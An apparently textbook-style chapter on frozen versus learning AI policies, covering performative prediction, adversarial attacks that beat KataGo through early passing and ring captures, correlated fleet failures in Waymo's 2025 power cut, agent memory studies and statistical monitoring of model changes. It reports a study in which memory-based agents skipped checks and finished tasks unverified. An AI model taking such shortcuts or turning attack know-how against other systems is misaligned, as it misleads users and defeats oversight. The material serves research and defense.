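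A forecast can be accurate without being useful. For example, a website's forecasts of apple prices could cause those prices to double and still turn out to be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines the general problem, in which a predictor can shape outcomes and still look accurate when someone checks it against them.

### Stability and optimality

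Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The model's loss on an example z is ℓ(z; θ), and its performative risk is the average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other θ gives a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower average loss on the data that the model's deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on that data therefore returns the same model.

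The stable and optimal models can differ because retraining selects the model that would have done best on the latest data, without accounting for how people would have responded to each alternative. In the apple example, the stable and optimal forecasts are both $20 if the model minimizes squared error and the forecast does not affect how widely prices vary. But a prediction can also make outcomes easier or harder to predict.

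Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ for one type of coin and 0.5 − θ for another, while the actual chances are 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2θ.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads, first type | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
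| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is overconfident, but this makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would gradually remove the overconfidence and turn it into the stable model, which has a larger average error, so a developer who had found the optimal model would do better to freeze it.

### When retraining settles

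Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change, and γ is the least that the loss curves upward as the parameters change. For squared error in the apple example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is met if the average price moves by less than $1 for every $1 change in the forecast. It moves by 50 cents, so each retraining halves the error.

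With a stronger response, retraining can fail to settle. If sellers added $1.50 for every $1 in the forecast, successive forecasts would be $10, $25, $47.50 and $81.25, and would keep rising. A response in the opposite direction can make forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a jam, which leaves it clear, and crowd onto it whenever the app forecasts a clear road. An app that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between the two forecasts and be wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which no stable model exists and the optimal prediction is halfway between the two outcomes.

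The theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when its developers deploy it. But real sellers may take months to react, and apple prices also change with the harvest. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the framework relies on people's responses being smooth and does not derive those responses from what people want. The framework is therefore better suited to a crowd that adjusts gradually than to an opponent looking for a single weak spot.

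### Why a fixed policy is an easy target

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who studies enough rounds will notice the preference for rock and always play paper, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. The program will never correct the imbalance because its policy is frozen.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) expresses the general point mathematically. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the attacker's action, a, and the victim's action, b. If the victim's policy, π_v, is fixed, the attacker can average over everything the victim might do:

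T_attacker(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) × T(s, a, b, s′)

The victim is now part of the attacker's environment, which stays the same while the attacker learns. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-player problem and can solve it by trial and error, much as the fraudsters in the payment example learned to look low-risk. If the victim were learning too, T_attacker would keep changing, and a trick that worked in earlier games might fail in later ones.

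A fixed policy with memory is harder to exploit because it can respond to what the opponent has just done. But it will respond the same way the next time the same history occurs, so an opponent can still learn to exploit it.

Some fixed policies cannot be exploited. A program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, however long they study it. In a game as complex as Go, though, nobody can compute a policy without weaknesses, so how exploitable a fixed policy is in practice depends on how hard its weaknesses are to find.

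### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Each attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

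The earliest attack got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, so they trained a new attacker.

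The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the original version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million, a search that can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

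The same attacker loses to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo instead of learning to play Go well. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but using the attack afterwards took little. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot online without computer help.

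KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. This worked against the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against a version of KataGo from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defenses. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network that KataGo used with a vision transformer, in case the original type was the cause of the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each finished version:

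| Defended version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. All the other attacks in the table used rings of stones in slightly different shapes, which human players find about equally easy to handle.

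The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the 65% win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. But another attacker, trained in the last round, still won 42% when its opponent searched 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. This favors a defender who can keep updating. They suggest defenses that change during play but did not test one. Every version they attacked was frozen while the attacker trained, so their results show only that replacing one frozen policy with another was not enough. A later result outside Go is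 more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attackers and language models against each other, and the models became more robust on tests kept separate from that training.

### Learning agents can be manipulated too

A learning agent can stop falling for the same trick, but its opponents may supply the data it learns from. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a bank whose loan applicants change details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank retrains on these records, it learns partly from data that applicants altered to influence it.

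Feedback can amplify the manipulation. If the apple sellers agree to add another $2 to every price, the average becomes 12 + 0.5 × forecast, and the retrained forecast settles at $24 instead of $20. A frozen forecast would be less accurate, but the sellers could not change it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learning program can do much worse than the frozen one. Suppose it plays whatever beats the opponent's most common move over the last ten rounds. An opponent who knows this can count their own last ten moves, predict the program's next move and win every round. The frozen program, which favors rock, loses only one more round in every ten than it wins.

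This follows because every learning algorithm is itself a fixed function of the history. An opponent who knows that function still faces an unchanging problem, although a larger one. A learning program can protect itself by choosing partly at random or by keeping its learning rule secret, but a frozen program can do the same with its policy. Learning helps most when the agent can adapt faster than its opponents and they have little control over its data.

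### Why copies fail together

All copies of a policy share the same weaknesses, and different policies trained in a similar way may share some of them. An attacker trained only against KataGo used the ring attack to win 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

Copies can also fail together without an opponent. Suppose a company has 800 driverless cars and each needs help from a person 1% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, such as a badly parked van on one street and a fallen branch on another, an average of eight cars will need help at once. The chance that 20 or more do is less than one in 4,000. Suppose instead that the cause is a citywide event that happens 1% of the time and confuses every car. The average is still eight, but either no cars need help or all 800 do. A support team large enough for the unrelated problems would be overloaded during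 the citywide event.

When human drivers face the same event, some go ahead while others hesitate. Cars with the same policy are more likely to hesitate together. Cars that keep learning would also respond alike if they shared every update, but frozen cars will keep responding the same way until the company intervenes.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

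The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Fortune (2025) described some cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross, and others that stopped in the middle of an intersection, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

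The system coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and employees took longer to answer. The Voice of San Francisco reported after a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants.

When requests arrive faster than a team can answer them, the backlog keeps growing, as it did with the camera images in the earlier example. Waiting cars can also block others, as Smith observed of some of Waymo's cars in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A particular car may then have to move before the rest can.

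Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. A brief wait does little harm when one car requests a check, but the harm depends on how many others request one at the same time. A rule that suited a small fleet therefore became harmful as the fleet grew, even if each car's decisions were as good as before.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Its filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, and some stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars blocked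 firefighters on their way to two fires.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. The 7,000 successful crossings support his assessment of the software, but the software also generated more requests for help than the support team could handle. Either more staff or fewer requests could have reduced the delays.

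Waymo made both operational and technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces requests. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo director told the March hearing that cars with this information do not need to request help at dark lights. Because the cars share their software, one update can correct the problem across the fleet.

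The update deals with power cuts, but other events can still affect many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display left dozens of Waymo cars stranded, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

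## Learning through memory while the weights stay fixed

Waymo had to change its software before its cars could respond differently to the next power cut. Agents built on language models can sometimes improve without such an update by writing down what they have learned and reading it later. They keep these notes in external memory, such as files or a database outside the model's parameters.

Suppose a bank's support agent receives a request for a replacement card. It might learn from the case in four steps:

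1. The agent orders the card, which goes to the customer's old address.
2. The customer complains, and an employee records that the agent should have confirmed the address first.
3. The agent writes a lesson: "When a customer asks for a new card, confirm the address before ordering."
4. A month later, another customer asks for a new card. The agent searches its memory, finds the lesson and confirms the address.

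The parameters θ are the same for both customers, but the history h now includes the lesson, so the agent acts differently. (Whether it still counts as frozen depends on whether the notes are part of h or part of the system.) *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives an equation for this kind of agent, which in simpler notation is:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here, s is the current situation, M is the memory and c is one item in it. The agent retrieves item c with probability μ(c | s, M). After reading it, the model takes action a with probability p(a | s, c). The function p stays the same because the weights are fixed, but the policy as a whole changes whenever M changes.

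Suppose the model confirms the address 90% of the time after reading the right lesson and 20% of the time after reading anything else. If the search finds the right lesson 70% of the time, the agent confirms the address in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of cases. If similar notes pile up and the search succeeds only 40% of the time, the rate falls to 48%, even though the lesson is still in memory. A perfect search would raise the rate to 90%, and going higher would take a better lesson or a better model.

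### What the agent can store

An agent's memory can hold several kinds of item, which suit different purposes:

| Item | In the bank example | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The whole conversation and the complaint | Keeps details that may matter later | Long, and the agent must work out the lesson each time |
| Written rule | "Confirm the address before ordering" | Short and easy to apply | May be wrong or too broad |
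| Retrieved document | The bank's policy on replacement cards | Available before the first mistake | Does not improve with the agent's experience |
| Skill | Instructions and a program that compares the two addresses | Carries out the same steps every time | Repeats any bug every time |

*Memento-Skills* describes a system that stores skills as folders of instructions and code and records how often each one succeeds. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, picks the skill most likely to be responsible and rewrites it. If a skill keeps failing, the system can write a new one instead. It then runs the changed skill on a test case and restores the old version if the test fails.

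The system was more accurate than a version with a static skill library, by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Skills transferred best when they matched the subjects in the test. However, the judge that provided the feedback compared each answer with the correct one, and a deployed agent rarely has an answer key.

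### Keeping past attempts or changing the weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with weight updates under the same conditions. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and attempted 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated science laboratory and a database. The tasks within an environment had much in common. For instance, all 22 coding tasks involved bugs in the same repository.

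The agent made 16 attempts at each task and received a score before it learned from them. It then learned from those attempts, practiced the same task again and moved on to the next one. The scores therefore measure how much the agent's experience with earlier tasks helped it with a new one. The researchers ran each environment with five different task orders, which gave 20 streams of tasks.

For memory, the researchers put complete past attempts, with their feedback, into the context, which is the text the model receives. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more once about 76,000 tokens were used. The more successful method for updating weights was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above its group's average.

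| Success rate | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| GRPO alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts alone | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Past attempts alone provided most of the benefit. Adding GRPO raised the mean by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on the apps. With a less selective memory, which also kept failed attempts and stopped storing attempts when full, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 streams. Changing the weights does not always help. SDPO, which trains the model to imitate the answers it gives after seeing extra information about the task, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than no adaptation.

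Agents with past attempts in context also worked faster. They searched the code less and, in the apps, almost stopped looking up documentation, presumably because they could copy procedures that had worked before. More of their attempts finished within the turn limit.

However, they often skipped checks that the current task still needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. In one task from the apps, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one run with past attempts alone, it requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and finished without checking. In a run with GRPO as well, it calculated the right share, $29.75, and read back the requests before it finished. On this task, 10 of 16 runs succeeded with past attempts alone, and all 16 succeeded with both.

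Adding GRPO made such checks more common in all four environments while keeping most of the time savings. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the reward corrects shortcuts that the past attempts encourage, but they did not test this by requiring or preventing checks. Checking does not always help. In one database task, every attempt failed, including those that queried the database first, apparently because the grader required a row order that the task had not specified.

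The study used one small model and a simple form of memory. A stronger model might need fewer reminders to check its work, and a searchable memory might hold more experience than fits in the context.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

The agents in that study practiced each task many times with an automatic grader, but a company's agent usually gets one chance with each customer and much less feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much an agent can learn from the feedback a company might realistically have.

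Their agent handled 97 banking tasks in conversation with simulated customers. To find the bank's rules, it had to search about 700 policy documents. A task succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent went through all the tasks four times under one of three conditions:

- With no learning, it could search the documents but kept nothing from earlier conversations.
- With a verdict, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, which is one bit of information.
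- With a correction, it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure.

In the two learning conditions, the agent wrote at most one new rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that". If the feedback told it only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. It could not save anything during a conversation, so it never stored a mistake it was confident about before the feedback arrived.

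| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 |

For Mistral Large, a verdict raised the success rate 1.6-fold and a correction raised it 2.6-fold. The agent without memory could already search every policy document, so the gains came from experience rather than access to the rules. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate 1.6-fold. The researchers did not test it with verdicts alone because they wanted to save money.

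Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than store answers, even though it met every task four times, because the customer's words differed each time and the agent had to recognize when a rule applied. They also found that a model could benefit from another model's rules. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 31.4% with Mistral Large's.

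These replies show that the rules were more than recorded conversations, but the results of the first pass suggest that they did not help much with new problems. By the end of that pass, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral Large with corrections solved only 9 of the 97 tasks, compared with 6 for the agent without memory. By the fourth pass, it solved 23. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own decisive rule. The study is therefore evidence that memory helps when the same situation returns, while the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues is evidence that it can help with different tasks in a familiar environment.

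A rule in memory does not guarantee success either. Mistral Large with corrections failed 35% of the time on tasks it had solved in the previous pass. With verdicts, it failed 12% of the time, but it had solved fewer tasks.

The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested, so they have a commercial interest in a positive result. They have released their test software and data for others to check. They ran each condition only once. The feedback in their tests was always right, whereas real customers and employees sometimes give late or mistaken feedback.

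### When old lessons stop being right

Both studies kept the rules of the environment fixed, so correct lessons stayed correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes four tests, one of which is the Wikipedia test described earlier. Each covers a different kind of change, and most use the same small model. Some of these changes make earlier lessons irrelevant or false.

Two of the study's eight methods leave the weights unchanged. GEPA, which did best on the changed facts, repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps versions that score well, while ACE adds and removes entries in a written playbook. Of the methods that change the weights, the most informative were GRPO and SDFT. SDFT trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its own earlier answers.

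| Kind of change | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New domains | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA lost almost all its gain in finance after training on biology |
| Changed facts | Four monthly versions of Wikipedia | GRPO improved on changed facts without losing unchanged ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
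| Gradual drift | Predicting share prices from company reports | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years |
| Effects of the agent's own actions | Chains of connected tasks in Gmail | ACE and training on successful examples both helped | Success still fell as chains got longer |

SDFT tends to stay close to its earlier answers, which protected old skills when the subject changed but did not help the model replace outdated facts. GRPO avoided GEPA's loss of accuracy on unchanged facts, but its average gain on changed facts was only 1.6 points.

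*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough for most kinds of change. This seems to conflict with the finding by Mirtaheri and colleagues that past attempts in context were more useful than weight updates, but the studies differ in what they kept and how they measured success. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept complete attempts from an unchanging environment and scored the next task in it. In the first paper, GEPA and ACE kept a single text that they edited at each stage, and they were also scored on earlier and later stages, when the subject or the facts were different.

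The Gmail test supports this explanation. Its tasks shared an environment, and an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Nobody has tested both kinds of memory on both kinds of task, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the memory and how much to the tasks.

Some of GEPA's losses may also be easier to reverse than losses in the weights. Because the model has not changed, a developer who saved the finance instructions could reload them for the next finance question. Reloading them would not fix an outdated fact, which the agent has to replace wherever it appears.

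### How an agent's memory gets worse

A memory can fail even if every lesson was right when the agent wrote it. AgingBench, first released in May 2026 and later revised, measures how this happens. *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, which describes the benchmark, distinguishes four kinds of failure, each with its own measure:

- **Compression** removes details when the agent summarizes or extracts information. The measure is the share of test facts that are missing from memory after the last session.
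- **Interference** occurs when similar entries hide the right one. The measure is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory.
- **Revision** failures occur when the agent does not keep up with a change. The measure is the share of changed facts for which it gives a version other than the current one.
- **Maintenance** failures follow an operation on the memory. In the main tests, the researchers replaced the model that maintains the memory at session 30. They measured how many more facts were missing at the end than in an identical run without the replacement.

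The main tests simulate 50 conversations with one user, about 122,000 tokens in total. The user might give a library membership number in the first conversation and later mention the numbers of an uncle and a cousin. At ten points, the agent has to answer questions such as what the user's own number is. The benchmark compares the answers with a fixed key, so it needs no other model to grade them.

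The table shows some of the results with GPT-6 Luna, which maintained the memory and answered the questions. Interference is in percentage points of accuracy, and the other figures are percentages of facts.

| Memory | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages with search | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Extracted facts with search (Mem0) | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
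| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

A store of raw passages loses nothing, but the search often returns somebody else's number or an old version of a fact. Summaries stay short and handle changes better, but they lose many of the facts that never changed. The replacement barely lowers the values in the last row because they were already low.

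A summary can lose a fact without any decision to delete it. In one case, a user mentioned a favorite cosmetics brand once, in the fourth session. The summary kept it, but the line moved toward the end as the text grew, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through. The next few summaries were over their word limit, so the software cut off the end, and the brand disappeared. A different rule for shortening the text might have saved it.

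In some combinations, the memory hardly got worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the notebook, the losses were 1% for compression, 3 points for interference, 4% for revision and nothing for maintenance. When it received the entire history instead, it answered 97% of the factual questions correctly after 50 sessions, compared with 8% for the much older GPT-4o mini. So some of the decline comes from the limits of particular models.

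A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, still had trouble counting the versions of a fact that changed many times. In longer tests of 200 sessions, where it received the full history, its counting accuracy was 92% with six versions and 6% with 30, although it still gave the latest version correctly 83% of the time. An agent that needs such a count should probably update a number in a database at every change rather than work it out from text.

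The direct questions also overstate how well the memory would work in use. Accuracy fell when the agent had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to the user's nutritionist without being reminded of the name. Most of the wrong replies were complete-looking emails with the name missing or incorrect, while a minority asked the user for it.

Because the conversations are artificial and each 50-session test contains as much competing information as a 200-session test, the losses do not predict how quickly a real assistant's memory would decay. AgingBench also tests memory for facts about a user, not for lessons about how to act, so it can't show how long the gains in the banking study would last.

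### Finding the faulty step

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the agent failed to write the fact, find it or use it. AgingBench separates these possibilities by replacing parts of the memory system with an oracle, meaning a perfect substitute that knows which information is relevant. It asks the same question under three conditions:

1. The system works as usual.
2. The model receives the relevant entries from the system's own memory, so the search cannot fail.
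3. The model receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, so neither the search nor the writing can fail.

Suppose accuracy is 60% in the first condition, 75% in the second and 95% in the third. Perfect search recovers 15 points, which were lost to retrieval errors. The original passages recover another 20, which were lost to writing errors. The last 5 points were lost to errors in using the information, since the model had what it needed and still answered wrongly. The oracle also supplies competing information, such as the uncle's number, so the model must still choose which information to use.

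For a memory without a search step, such as a summary, the researchers skip the second condition and check whether the text contains the right answer. If the answer is missing, they count a writing error, and if it is present but the model missed it, they count a retrieval error.

In one test, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, and Alex's different app worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Better retrieval corrected three of them, including the store of raw passages. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversations. Mem0, for example, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

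The same mistake therefore needed different repairs, and a better search would have fixed only half of these systems. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* treats the results as a guide to the likely cause, not as an exact measure of how much each step contributed, because the steps can affect one another.

### Changing the model that maintains the memory

When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the new model inherits notes that another model wrote. In the maintenance test, the new model wrote all later notes while the old one kept answering the questions, so any difference from the run without a replacement came from how the new model managed the notes.

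Replacing a model with a weaker one can cause more facts to be lost. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, an extra 18% of the facts were missing by the end. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, it preserved an extra 21%. GPT-4o mini's own notebooks could also fail suddenly. In one run, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

But switching to a newer model can also cause an agent to lose facts from its memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept most facts in the memory that combined the latest session with a summary of earlier ones. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over, an extra 64% of the facts disappeared. The newer model tended to lose more facts in this type of memory even when it had maintained the memory from the start, so its general ability was a poor guide to how well it would preserve them. A developer would have to test the new model with the existing memory to find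 this problem before switching.

Losses were close to zero in all the systems that stored and searched separate entries, probably because the new model had less need to rewrite old ones. Exchanging memories was safer still in the banking study, where the new model could read the other model's rules but not change them. Both models did better with the exchanged memories than they had without a memory.

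## How to monitor a policy that does not change

A frozen policy is easier to monitor than one that keeps learning. If an engineer gives it the same history today as last month, it should assign each action the same probability. If it doesn't, something in the system has changed, such as the model, its instructions or the software that runs it. A continual learner's probabilities change as it learns, so a difference could be a fault or an improvement.

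Engineers can therefore use two kinds of check. The first is to run fixed test inputs on a schedule. Changes in the world don't affect these inputs, so a different result suggests that the system has changed. For an agent with external memory, each test has to start from the same saved copy of the memory. The second is to watch live traffic, meaning the inputs the agent receives, the actions it takes and any outcomes that come back. If the fixed test results stay the same, a change in live traffic probably comes from the world.

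| Fixed tests | Live traffic | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of a change, though both checks can miss one |
| Changed | Same | The system has changed, with little effect on current work so far |
| Same | Changed | The world has changed, or a fault is corrupting data before they reach the agent |
| Changed | Changed | A change in the system is affecting real work, or two changes have coincided |

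In the last case, engineers can run the old version on recent inputs. If its actions look normal, the system is the likely cause.

Both checks miss cases where the right answer to a familiar question has changed. For example, neither catches the support agent that still quotes the old 30-day refund period, because customers ask the same questions as before and the answer key for the fixed tests still lists "30 days" as correct.

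Test inputs can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. At first, the routing fault at Anthropic described earlier affected about 0.8% of one model's requests. If each of 100 test inputs had an independent 0.8% chance of encountering the fault, the chance that all of them missed it would be 45%. Tests sent from a single account were probably more likely to miss it, because each user's requests tended to keep going to the same server.

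Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Fixed tests need to run through the same system as real work. The three edits that made Claude Code worse in 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so tests sent there would have missed the problem. Each edit also affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, according to InfoQ, so a test of one feature could miss a fault in another.

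### Choosing the fixed tests

A scored task, such as a set of exam questions, can show whether the system has gotten worse, but detecting a small change takes many questions. A probe shows only that the answers have changed, but it can cost less to run and detect smaller changes.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which found the 37 suspected changes described earlier, used the single letter "x" as its probe. The software asks for the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to them. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the software compares averages from two batches of N requests:

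S = average over tokens of |mean log probability in batch 1 − mean log probability in batch 2|

A permutation test can then show whether S is unusually large. The test shuffles all 2N answers into two random batches, recalculates S and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In experiments on altered models, the method detected changes as small as one additional training step. Running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a scored test of 100 algebra questions.

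*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without log probabilities. Only 23% of the working services that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned them. The method instead uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature setting, a tiny change in the model can break the tie and alter the visible answer.

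The software finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only visible text.

Neither probe can show whether a change did any harm. A developer could run a probe every hour and use the more expensive scored tasks when its result changes.

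### Two-sample tests on inputs

For live traffic, the simplest approach is to compare a recent sample of inputs with an older one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Rahman and Tabassum used on the numeric columns of their loan data, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x. With n values in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. Suppose the largest gap is at a risk score of 20, with 50% of last month's scores at or below it and 43% of this month's. Then D is 0.07. With 100 scores in each sample, the limit is 0.19 and the test detects no change. With 1,000, the limit is 0.06 and the test flags a change.

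With a million scores in each sample, the limit is 0.002, so the test would detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points. A statistically significant change may be far too small to affect any decision. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that detecting even a real shift does not show how it affects the model. The shift may also come from a fault in the data pipeline instead of a change in the population, and the two need different repairs.

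### CUSUM

A two-sample test treats each comparison separately, so it can miss a small change that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence over time. A common version that looks for increases is:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for random variation. The method raises an alarm when the running total, C, reaches a threshold, h. Values below μ + k reduce the total, but it never falls below zero, so a long period of good results cannot delay the response to a later problem.

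Suppose the warehouse robot normally stops in 41 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 2. Its wheels wear slightly, and the average rises to 43. An engineer sets k = 1 and h = 10:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance (cm) | 42 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 44 | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

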